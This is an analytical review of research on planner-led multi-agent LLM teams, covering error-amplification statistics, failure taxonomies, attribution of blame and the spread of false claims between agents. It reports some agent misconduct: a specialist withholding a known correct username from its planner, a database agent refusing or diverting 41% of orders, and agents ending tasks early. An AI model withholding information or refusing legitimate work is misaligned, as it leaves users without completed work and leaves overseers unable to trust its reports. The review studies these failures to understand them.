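Kim and colleagues use "error amplification" for two different measures. At the level of tasks, it is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The paper's average success rates are 0.466 for a single agent, 0.370 for independent agents and 0.463 for a planner-led team, so the ratios are:

Independent agents: (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18

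Planner-led team: (1 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.537 / 0.534 ≈ 1.01

On the four benchmarks with 50 or more tasks, independent agents failed on average about 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and planner-led teams about 1.01 times as often. Across all six benchmarks, these ratios are about 1.14 and 1.03. Kim and colleagues put the task-level figures at about 1.1 to 1.3. A ratio of 17.2 would be impossible here because the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every task would have a ratio of 1.87.

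The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The planner-led team's ratio was 0.57 on finance and 1.66 on crafting. On finance, even the independent agents, with their supposed 17-fold amplification, failed about 30% less often than the single agent.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 belong to the other measure, which Kim and colleagues call trace-level. It estimates, from the tokens in each run's records, how much extra work coordination failures between agents cause. Peer discussion has a value of 7.8 and the hybrid 5.1. Independent agents have the highest value, but it is hard to see what the measure captures in them, because they never communicate. The paper records no coordination failures among them, and they took only 58% more turns than a single agent. The misquotation is understandable because the paper elsewhere describes the 17.2 as the result of individual mistakes cascading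 into the final output.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a design's amplification value helps to predict its success rate. They used a regression, an equation that predicts the success rate from amplification and other features, such as the model's general ability and the number of tools. Amplification had no significant effect on its own (*p* = 0.66), but it interacted significantly with the single agent's success rate (*p* = 0.02), so that designs with high amplification did relatively worse where single agents did well. This interaction remained significant when the analysis allowed for results from the same benchmark being related, but not when it corrected for testing 19 effects at once.

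The regression is also a weak test, because it gives each design the same amplification value on every benchmark. With only five values, it is difficult to separate the effect of amplification from that of anything else that differs between the designs. Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences in performance better than error propagation does.

The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 is also poor evidence that a planner catches errors, because the independent agents could neither correct one another nor vote on an answer. A vote might have removed some of the same errors without a planner, at least on tasks where several agents gave answers that could be compared.

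### The errors that became less common

Breaking errors down by type gives better evidence of what a planner can catch. Kim and colleagues built on an earlier taxonomy of multi-agent failures and counted how often agents contradicted themselves, let small numerical mistakes add up to an error of more than 5%, left out facts established earlier, or failed to coordinate.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Peer discussion | Planner-led |
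|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failure | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Kim and colleagues report that the planner reduced omissions by 66.8% and numerical drift by 24%. Both figures use a baseline near the top of the single agent's range. Measured from the bottom of that range, the reductions are about 47% and 12%, so the fall in omissions is still substantial. A planner that reads all the reports can apparently restore facts that a single agent would have omitted, even though messages between agents can lose information. The hybrid did worse in some respects. Its agents failed to coordinate in 12.4% of cases, and numerical drift rose to 26.4%.

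Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the planner's cross-checking of the specialists' work. But they did not test a planner-led team without this checking, so the improvement could also come from giving each specialist a narrower job. Fewer errors of these types also did not lead to more completed tasks on average. The designs with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than the single agent, but the planner-led team's average success rate was almost the same as the single agent's. Some teams may have made fewer mistakes but run out of steps before finishing.

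### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues use the same regression to derive a rule for choosing a design, which is that adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and hurts above that level. They reason that a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains.

The threshold comes from two coefficients. Adding agents has an estimated effect of 0.040 when the single agent's success rate is average, and this effect falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation increase in that rate. The effect reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the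 average to 0.66 above it.

The other coefficient is uncertain too. It loses significance when the analysis treats the six benchmarks as six clusters of related results (*p* = 0.105) or corrects for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.084). Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the threshold effect their most robust finding. The coefficient for the single agent's success rate itself is positive and remains significant under both corrections. This shows that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well, but not that adding agents stops helping at some point.

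They also checked the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted gain or loss in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. For each combination, they compared the single agent with the best of the four multi-agent designs, which tends to favour the teams because each result is based on only 20 tasks. The published results for the planner-led team alone match the rule in 12 of the 16 combinations. All four misses are on Terminal-Bench, where six models scored below 45% alone. The planner-led team did better than the single agent with two of those models, equally well with two and worse with two.

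Yang and Shi also point out that chance alone can produce the pattern the rule describes. The team's gain is its result minus the single agent's success rate, so if the single agent happens to do badly on its 20 tasks, its success rate looks low and the team's gain looks large. An unusually good run has the opposite effect.

The full regression has a mixed record at predicting which design will do best. It picked the best design for 87% of the configurations held out from fitting, but it had been fitted to other results from the same benchmarks. It also predicted that the hybrid would do best for each of three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, but the hybrid was not the best design for any of them. The measures of coordination add little. The full regression explains 37.3% of the variation in held-out results, while a much simpler one using the model's general ability and the numbers of tools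 and agents explains 36.0%.

### Overhead, similar answers and mixed teams

The planner-led team took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, an overhead of 285%. The hybrid's overhead was 515%. Because turns vary in length, these figures don't measure tokens or money. Kim and colleagues argue that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity left once a team grows beyond three or four. Their own test of team size is less clear-cut, because teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents improved up to seven agents before declining.

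Kim and colleagues also measured how similar the agents' outputs were, which is close to measuring homogenisation within a team. Their redundancy score was 0.41 for planner-led teams, 0.48 for independent agents and 0.50 for peer discussion. Higher redundancy was weakly correlated with lower success (−0.136), explaining less than 2% of the variation. This pattern was not consistent across the designs, because peer discussion had both the most similar outputs and the highest average success rate, 47.7%. In the regression, redundancy had no significant effect on its own and a small positive one as teams grew.

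Similar outputs may mean that several agents wasted effort on the same work, or that they all found the right answer, so these results give little reason to think that homogenisation caused the failures. A better test would vary how similar the outputs are while keeping the design and the tasks the same.

Using different models is one way to make a team's answers less alike. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, seven of them planner-led. The planner-led teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below uniform teams of the stronger model. Mixed peer-discussion teams scored 2 points above the uniform teams, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the mixed teams' stronger members.

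The average gap of 12.6 points depends on a doubtful baseline. A team with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the planner and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the specialists scored 42%. One part of the paper compares this team with a uniform Sonnet 4.5 team that scored 43%, and another part compares it with one that scored 32%. Using the lower baseline for both mixed Claude teams would reduce the average gap to about 9.4 points.

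A more important limitation is that six of the seven planner-led combinations mixed a strong model with a weaker one from the same company. Replacing strong agents with weaker ones would be expected to lower the score, so these results provide little evidence about whether different models make different mistakes. The seventh combination, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro planned for GPT-5 specialists, scored only 17%, compared with 37% for a uniform Gemini team and 34% for a uniform GPT-5 team. This suggests that some models work badly together, but one poor result on 100 questions is not enough to rule out mixing models from different companies.

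Within each company's models, a weak planner with strong specialists scored 2 to 5 points higher than a strong planner with weak specialists. A planner's mistake can mislead every specialist, but on web searches, finding the answer depends mostly on the specialists, and a good brief cannot make up for a poor search. The differences are small enough that chance could also explain them.

### Newer models

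Kim and colleagues repeated the web-browsing test with three models from the end of 2025. With GPT-5.2, a planner-led team scored 48% and a single agent scored 45%. The scores were 44% and 36% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 48% and 34% with Gemini 3 Flash. Only the last difference is clearly larger than chance would usually produce on 100 questions. Still, the planner-led team scored higher with all three models, whereas the older models had shown no average gain on this benchmark.

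Yang and Shi found nearly the opposite in customer service. They published their study plan in advance and tested six models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two from the Qwen 3.5 family, on simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. They compared a single agent with a team in which the planner talked to the customer, one specialist read and changed the company's database, and another gave advice on policy. Each design attempted 50 tasks three times for each combination of model and customer type. Of the 13 combinations that passed the technical checks, the team did worse in 12 and about as well in one. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average.

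Only two of these combinations clearly tested the claim that teams help when a single agent scores below 45%. The team lost in both, by 13 and 22 points. The rule was right in all ten combinations clearly above 45%, but so was the simpler prediction that the single agent always wins. With so few combinations and such varied results, Yang and Shi could not determine whether the team's disadvantage grew with the model's ability.

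The team's token limit was about four times what a single agent needed for one of its longer conversations. Attempts that hit this limit account for 74% of the loss. Removing the limit let the team match the single agent in one of the two cases below 45%, though the team used 5.5 times as many tokens. In the other case, the team remained 10 points behind.

The briefing also had a serious fault, because the planner never saw the definitions of the tools that its database specialist used. The specialist carried out only about a quarter of the planner's orders to change the database exactly as written, and it refused or diverted 41%. About 13% of the orders named a tool that did not exist. When Yang and Shi showed the planner the definitions in a small trial, the specialist carried out 13 of 18 orders as written, but they did not repeat the main experiment with the definitions included. The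 main result is therefore strong evidence against a planner that does not know what its specialists can do, and weaker evidence against planners in general.

Dividing the work also did not clearly prevent harmful actions. Failures in which the agents made a database change that was not in the reference solution fell from 55 to 43 in 1,950 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Failures in which the agents made no change when the task required one rose from 126 to 268.

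When a different model simulated the airline customer, the team using GPT-5-nano went from level with the single agent to 10 points ahead. This was the only clear gain for a team in the study, and it may well be due to chance, given the many comparisons made.

Other comparisons favour single agents too. Yang and Shi summarise work by Tran and Kiela, also from 2026, in which a single agent did best or tied for best at every fixed thinking budget except the smallest. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* reports a test on a simulated Mars rover. Dividing the work among separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning did not measurably improve decisions, and it took more tokens and time. As in the crafting tasks, a single model could process the whole situation at once.

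Agents that share work can also do badly when they deal with each other directly. The computer scientist Diyi Yang reports in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. Kim and colleagues measured a far smaller loss, 5.4%, for peer discussion on SWE-bench Verified. The loss may be larger in pairs because agents that each write part of a program have to make the parts fit together, whereas agents that discuss a problem can settle on one solution.

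## Where delegation failed in recorded runs

Success rates show how often a team fails, but not which agent went wrong or when. To find out, researchers read the logs of failed runs, which record each agent's messages and actions. Two of the main studies disagree about whether the planner or a specialist is usually to blame, at least partly because they assign blame by different rules.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

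For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 logs from seven systems doing programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Some of the systems, such as Microsoft's Magentic-One, have a central planner. Others, such as ChatDev, imitate a software company in which executives, programmers and reviewers pass work from one role to the next. The results therefore describe multi-agent systems in general, not only planner-led ones.

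Experts read 150 logs without fixed categories and grouped the failures they saw. They refined the definition of each group until independent annotators largely agreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88. Cemri and colleagues then had a language model apply the definitions to the full collection. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77, so the shares below include some labelling errors.

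| Group | Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
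| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending the task too early | 6.2% |

These percentages are shares of all failures, not of failed runs, because one log can contain several failures. Better checking would not necessarily fix 23.5% of failed runs, since a run with a bad check usually contains an earlier error too. The three groups rank in the same order in a smaller set of 210 logs, at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

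*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models. Incorrect checking distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other type of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones; with GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Some association between incorrect checking and failed runs was inevitable, because accepting a wrong final answer counts as an incorrect check. More surprisingly, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs succeeded despite an incorrect check.

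The group names also suggest causes that the counts cannot establish. Repeating steps is classed as a system design fault, for example, but a weak model might repeat steps even in a well-designed system. Cemri and colleagues tested the role of design more directly by repairing two systems without changing the underlying model.

| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
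| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding exercises) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2, mathematics, GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2, mathematics, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

ChatDev's new prompts let only the senior agent in a conversation end it. Its new structure sent work back for revision until an agent playing the chief technology officer accepted it. AG2's new structure divided the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the work.

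The largest gain is on a set of 32 programs, where ChatDev's successes rose from 8 to 13, and chance could explain much of that increase. The extra rounds also gave the agents more computation. Design clearly matters to some extent, but even the repaired ChatDev failed on most of the programs.

### A login that kept failing

In one of Cemri and colleagues' logs, a faulty brief led to a failed task. The planner, which this system calls a supervisor, told a phone agent to retrieve contact information and to log in with the user's email address. The phone agent read the phone app's documentation and found that the username should be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and did not report this to the planner. The login failed, the planner did not ask why, and further attempts also failed.

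Cemri and colleagues use this log as an example of withheld information, but the planner made the first mistake by giving the wrong username. The specialist did not report the correct one, and the planner then failed to investigate. Correcting any one of these mistakes would probably have saved the task, so the log alone does not establish who was responsible.

### Which agent, and at which step

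In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success, with the earlier steps left as they were and the later ones adjusted. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest, which in the failed login is the planner's brief.

The rule separates the cause of a failure from its first visible sign. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adopts it because the mismatch in the final answer may be a late consequence of an earlier error. But Zhang and colleagues' formal version also assumes that all later actions become correct. Taken literally, this assumption would make almost any early mistake decisive, even a harmless one. In practice, they asked annotators to pick the most serious mistake, which requires judgement.

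The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs, 58 from Magentic-One and the rest from 126 automatically assembled teams. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels and settled those by discussion. They worked from the logs and did not rerun the tasks with the mistake corrected.

Rerunning would not settle every case either, since a corrected run might succeed by luck. Yan and colleagues built a tool that lines up several runs by milestones, such as when the agents have found a particular fact, so that developers can see where successful and failed runs diverge.

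Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could reproduce the experts' labels. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. These are averages over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
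| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Finding the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the step because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent if that agent acted several times. Even the best method for finding the step was barely better than guessing, and on the longest Magentic-One logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero. They were more useful when their results were combined across many logs, where each correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One.

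Later methods do better without using a general-purpose model to read the log. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores each step with a small dedicated model. It beat the methods based on language models at finding the faulty step in Who&When, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. The score also depends on a step's position in the log, so some of the gain may come from learning where mistakes usually occur. A method in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives every step a reward and identifies the step with the lowest reward as the error. That would find the worst action, which may not be the earliest decisive one.

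Better models may not remove the disagreement, because part of it is about what counts as the cause. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final answers and the same definitions of failure, and they still disagreed about the detailed reasons. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) departs from the earliest-mistake rule. If an agent makes up a fact and a later verifier explicitly assigned to catch such errors misses it, the paper blames the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until then.

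### How often the planner is at fault

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, built planner-led systems for four kinds of work: writing research reports, coding, browsing the web and answering questions from retrieved documents. GPT-4o was the planner in all of them. Annotators blamed each failure on either the planner, for planning or routing errors, or a specialist, for errors in using tools. On average, the planner was responsible for 67.7% of failures. Its share was highest in the retrieval system, at 79.0%, and lowest in web browsing, at 63.8%.

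The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study blamed Magentic-One's web-browsing specialist more often than its planner. This result is hard to attribute to the systems themselves, because Zhu and colleagues modelled their coding system on Magentic-One, and both studies used GPT-4o and some of the same benchmarks.

The rules for assigning blame are a better explanation. Suppose the web specialist returns the wrong page, the planner notices and sends it back, and after several more attempts the planner loses track of what it has tried and gives up. Under the earliest-mistake rule, this would probably count as the specialist's failure, but Zhu and colleagues' annotators could call it a planning error. The researchers acknowledge that specialists' failures get counted as planning errors in this way, and that this partly explains the planner's high share. They also do not report how many failures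 they examined or how well the annotators agreed. The 67.7% is therefore a rough estimate of how often a failure appears in planning, and probably overstates how often it begins there.

### From splitting the task to stopping

For their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues worked backwards from known answers to create 679 tasks with a checkpoint at each step. One began as a question about the director of *The White Ribbon*. The final task required a vision agent to recognise the film, a second agent to look up its director, and a third to add the film to a playlist. They tested more than 20 models as planners, each with seven specialists based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

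**Splitting the task wrongly.** The taxonomy has no category for a bad split, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy fell from 92% at the first step to 22% at the second. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to splitting tasks too aggressively at the start, but they did not test that explanation by giving the model a ready-made plan. A planner can also lose a requirement before the work begins. Cemri and colleagues describe something similar in ChatDev, where a user asked for a Wordle game without a fixed word list and the program used one anyway.

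**Choosing the wrong specialist.** Zhu and colleagues studied this choice through the planner's uncertainty. If the planner gives specialist *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of being the right one to act next, the entropy of the choice is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The entropy is 0 bits if the planner assigns all its probability to one specialist, 1 bit if it splits the probability equally between two, and about 2.8 bits if it splits it equally among all seven. A planner that assigns all its probability to the wrong specialist also scores 0, because entropy measures only how spread out the probabilities are.

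They describe how average entropy changes over time *t* with the equation

*H*(*t*) = *A*e^(−γ*t*) sin(ω*t* + φ) + β ln(*t* + 1) + *H*₀

The first term represents swings in uncertainty that die away as the planner settles on an approach. *A* is the initial size of these swings. The second term represents uncertainty that grows as the history gets longer, and β sets how fast. *H*₀ is a constant baseline.

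The equation matched the measurements well for all six models fitted. But it has six adjustable values and the main fits cover only six steps, so it could easily match closely even if the theory behind it were wrong.

A more informative test replaced the specialists' reports with correct evidence, which reduced *A* from 3.16 to 0.49 and β from 0.47 to 0.16. Much of the planner's uncertainty therefore seems to come from those reports, which is another reason to be cautious about the 67.7%. Adding deliberate noise raised *A* to 9.85, as expected, but β was 0.32, below its value in the ordinary runs.

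As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues tested making planners reason less. Switching GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort cut its token use by about 69% and raised the share of steps it completed correctly from 25.1% to 30.2%. Turning off reasoning in Qwen3-Max raised its share of correct steps to 41.3%.

Their explanation is that long reasoning crowds out the instructions and reports in the planner's context. That may be true of GPT-5, but not of reasoning models in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering, and it completed the most whole tasks of any planner (44.1%). Even with the remedy, GPT-5's step success rate was half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 60.8%.

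**Leaving context out of the brief.** Withheld information accounts for only 0.8% of the failures in the taxonomy, and lost conversation history for 2.8%. Both are probably undercounts, because an annotator can tell that an agent withheld something only if the log records that the agent had it. If the user said something before the log begins and the planner never passes it on, the brief may look complete.

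**Misreading a report.** The retrieval system had the highest share of planner failures, and its planner often could not reconcile conflicting reports. But differences in how accurately planners read reports don't seem to explain why some planners do better than others. Zhu and colleagues scored how faithfully each planner used its specialists' reports, and every model got between 58 and 70, while success on whole tasks ranged from 7% to 44%. GPT-5 scored 92.7 out of 100 for detecting and recovering from specialists' errors, but completed only 11.7% of the tasks.

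Some failures may arise after the planner has read a report correctly. In Cemri and colleagues' logs, agents acted against their own reasoning seven times as often as they ignored another agent's input. For example, a planner might conclude that a report is unreliable and then rely on it anyway.

**Stopping too early.** Premature endings account for 6.2% of the failures in the taxonomy. Going on too long is more common, with repeated steps and failures to recognise when to stop together accounting for 28.1%. Zhu and colleagues saw both problems in their planners and attribute them to the planner losing track of its progress on the task. A loop wastes tokens but is easy to detect automatically, whereas a planner that stops early may hand over an incomplete answer that looks finished. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found a related failure in one of their forecasting runs, where later stages gave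 a confident probability without checking whether earlier stages had found any substantial evidence.

### When specialists keep strictly to their roles

A specialist can sometimes make up for a weak planner by doing more than its role allows. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir kept the planning language model and its loop the same and compared language-model specialists with symbolic ones, which apply fixed logical rules and cannot guess.

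The team had to solve a logic puzzle about four houses, working out who lives in each one and its colour, pet and drink. One specialist had clues about which attributes go together, such as the milk drinker owning the bird. Another had clues about the houses' relative positions, and the third had clues about which combinations are impossible. The planner had none of these clues. It chose which specialist to query and what to query it about, and a shared record tracked the remaining possibilities.

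| Specialists | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Unsupported eliminations | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, clues in plain English | 48 | 13 | 4 | Yes |
| Language models, clues in a logic-programming style | 40 | 14 | 12 | Yes |
| Symbolic solvers | 31 | 5 | 0 | No |

An elimination is unsupported if the specialist could not justify it from its own clues. The language-model team using plain English made 4 unsupported eliminations in 36 checked actions, and the team using the logic style made 12 in 63, yet both reached the correct solution. The symbolic team never made an unjustified move, but it got stuck while the planner kept asking the same specialists similar questions.

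Osama and colleagues conclude that success with language-model specialists can hide poor planning. The comparison rests on a single puzzle and mostly on single runs, so it shows only that this can happen. The planner also may not have caused the stall. Each deduction in the solution needs only one specialist's clues, the shared facts and the rule that no value appears twice, so asking every specialist about every attribute in turn might have solved the puzzle. Osama and colleagues do not report such a test, which would show whether the planner chose its questions badly or the symbolic solvers could do too little with each one. They report that the symbolic team succeeded once they added checks on the planner's steps and a review of its plans, which suggests that planning was at least part of the problem.

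### Would questioning the brief have helped?

The phone agent could have prevented the failed login by questioning its brief. Its documentation contradicted its instructions, and a one-line reply would have given the planner the right username. A specialist needs no outside evidence to notice that a brief is ambiguous. When Anthropic's lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", a subagent could have asked which years it meant.

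A specialist without access to the user's request cannot detect other mistakes, such as a brief that names the wrong company. A specialist could do little about a planner that loops or stops too early, unless it could also monitor the progress of the whole task.

The taxonomy gives only a rough estimate of how many failures agents could prevent by asking questions. Failing to ask for clarification makes up 6.8% of the total, but that figure includes cases where the planner did not ask the user and excludes cases like the login, which Cemri and colleagues classified as withheld information.

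A specialist's objections also help only if the planner responds well to them. In Yang and Shi's customer-service experiment, the database specialist often refused the planner's orders, and the team still did worse than a single agent. A specialist that explains what is wrong and suggests an alternative would probably help more than one that only refuses. Osama and colleagues, who would have counted such suggestions as a breach of the specialist's role, looked for them in their specialists' reasoning and found none.

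Giving specialists an explicit duty to question their briefs would also change which agent is blamed for a failure. Under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the failed login would then count against the phone agent, for missing a chance to recover. The planner's share of failures would fall even if both agents behaved exactly as before.

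## How one false statement spreads through a team

The failed login showed up at once, but many errors surface later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. Among the runs from the Who&When dataset, the median was five steps for made-up facts and 8.5 for misread observations, although only ten runs involved a misreading. In 90% of the Magentic-One runs, the agents never used evidence in the log that contradicted the error. In 20% of the runs by automatically assembled teams, the manager gave the group the wrong task.

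Logs of failed runs leave out the errors that agents caught. Researchers can track both caught and missed errors by inserting a known false statement and following it from agent to agent. Their experiments suggest that a planner's false statement reaches far more of the team than a specialist's. In chains where each agent revises the previous agent's answer, later agents correct more errors than they add, but many errors survive.

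### When an error grows

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) represent a team as a network, with an arrow from each agent to any agent that reads its output. They count an agent as adopting a false claim if it states the claim or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

In each round, an agent that reads a colleague holding the claim adopts it with probability β. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, then

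*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. While few agents hold the claim, the expression in square brackets is roughly β times the sum of the *s*ⱼ(*t*), and the claim spreads if

βρ(*A*) > δ

Here *A* is the table of who reads whom, and its spectral radius, ρ(*A*), measures how much the connections multiply a claim per round over the long run. For a planner that exchanges text with *n* specialists, ρ(*A*) is √*n*, because a claim can travel from the planner to any of the *n* specialists and back in two rounds. These *n* routes multiply the claim by *n* every two rounds, or by √*n* per round.

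Take a planner with four specialists, so that ρ = 2, and let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.2. Since 0.5 × 2 = 1 is greater than 0.2, the claim spreads, but its reach in the first rounds depends on who made the error:

| Expected number of agents holding the claim, out of five | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's summary contains the error | 1 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| One specialist's report contains the error | 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

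The planner's error reaches all four specialists in the first round, and on average two of them adopt it. The specialist's error goes first to the planner, and reaches the other specialists only if the planner adopts it and passes it on.

False claims die out in the long run if the planner rarely adopts them. If it adopts a specialist's false claim only 1% of the time, while specialists still adopt the planner's claims half the time, the left side of the condition becomes √(4 × 0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.14, which is less than 0.2. But an error in the planner's own summary would still mislead two specialists on average in the first round. The growth condition is therefore a poor guide to the damage from a wrong brief, because one round may be enough to ruin the work.

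The condition also fails for one-way chains. A claim cannot return to an agent that has passed it on, so ρ = 0 and the condition predicts that no error will grow. Yet when Xie and colleagues inserted a marker into a chain of five agents, it reached about 92% of them. The condition describes growth sustained over many rounds, but a marker needs only four hand-offs to reach the end of a five-agent chain.

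The full equation closely fitted the spread of the marker in all four network structures tested. This is weak evidence for the equation, because β and δ were chosen separately for each structure and there were only four later rounds to match. The marker was a random codeword, and any agent that repeated it counted as having adopted it, so the test measured copying, which may not spread in the same way as belief.

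### A planner's error and a specialist's error

In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues gave one agent an outdated notice about where to find the project's data. They tried this in six frameworks for building agent teams, giving the notice to the first agent or the coordinator. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer.

They then compared giving the notice to the manager with giving it to a specialist in the two planner-led frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. It spread to 100% of the team in both when the manager received it, but to 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when a specialist did.

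These teams had four agents, so a specialist that adopted the notice and told nobody would alone account for 25%. Figures below 25% suggest that the specialist often did not adopt the notice, or that the manager never called on it. Part of the gap may reflect whether any agent adopted the error, rather than how far it spread. The notice was part of the agent's standing instructions, which models tend to follow more readily than a claim in another agent's report. The direction of the result is plausible, but the tenfold difference in LangGraph may not apply to errors that agents make on their own.

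Earlier work seemed to show that hierarchies resist errors. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems and tested them on coding, mathematics, translation and judging text. Average scores fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones, where agents talk back and forth as equals, and 23.7 in linear ones, where work passes down a chain. (The paper's conclusion gives larger falls for the hierarchies, of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors.)

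However, the faulty agent in the hierarchies was always a subordinate. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that receives several versions of an answer from agents doing the same subtask. A planner whose specialists work on different parts of a task usually has no second version to compare.

They also tried making the agents that hand out work faulty, though only in a flat and a linear system. Of 164 coding problems, the flat system solved 25.3% with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty assistant. The linear system solved 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder. The gaps are only seven or eight problems each, so chance could explain them, but they are in the same direction as the later results from CrewAI and LangGraph. A hierarchy can contain a specialist's error if the planner has something to compare it with,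 but it protects much less against the planner's own errors.

How noticeable an error is can matter as much as where it starts. In some of Huang and colleagues' systems, adding errors improved the results. In one case, an obvious bug led a second agent to ask for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an existing bug. Raising the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60% helped three systems, apparently because the errors became too obvious to miss. Syntax errors did less damage than valid code that did the wrong thing.

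More recent experiments focus on errors that are harder to see. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) inserts factual errors by changing a single name, relation, date or quantity in a message. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies communication faults, including those that cause failures with no visible sign.

Encouraging agents to object can also limit the spread. A faulty coder reduced one linear system's success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%, but the rate recovered to 70.7% when Huang and colleagues told every agent that it could challenge the work it received. This suggests that letting specialists question their briefs may help, although a wrong brief is often harder to spot than a bug in code.

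### How often later agents repair an error

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) counted the errors repaired in chains of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. A "planner" proposed an answer, an "executor" answered after seeing the proposal, and a "critic" gave the final answer. The planner was the first of three agents to attempt the same question and did not divide the work among them.

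Barrak built eight chains from three models and reported repairs and spoiled answers as percentages. For AGIEval, a set of questions from standardised exams, those percentages correspond to the following counts, which also reproduce the average final accuracy of the eight chains:

| Role and model | Cases | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor: Claude Sonnet 4 | 789 | 79 | 2 |
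| Executor: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 10 | 2 |
| Executor: GPT-4o | 526 | 12 | 7 |
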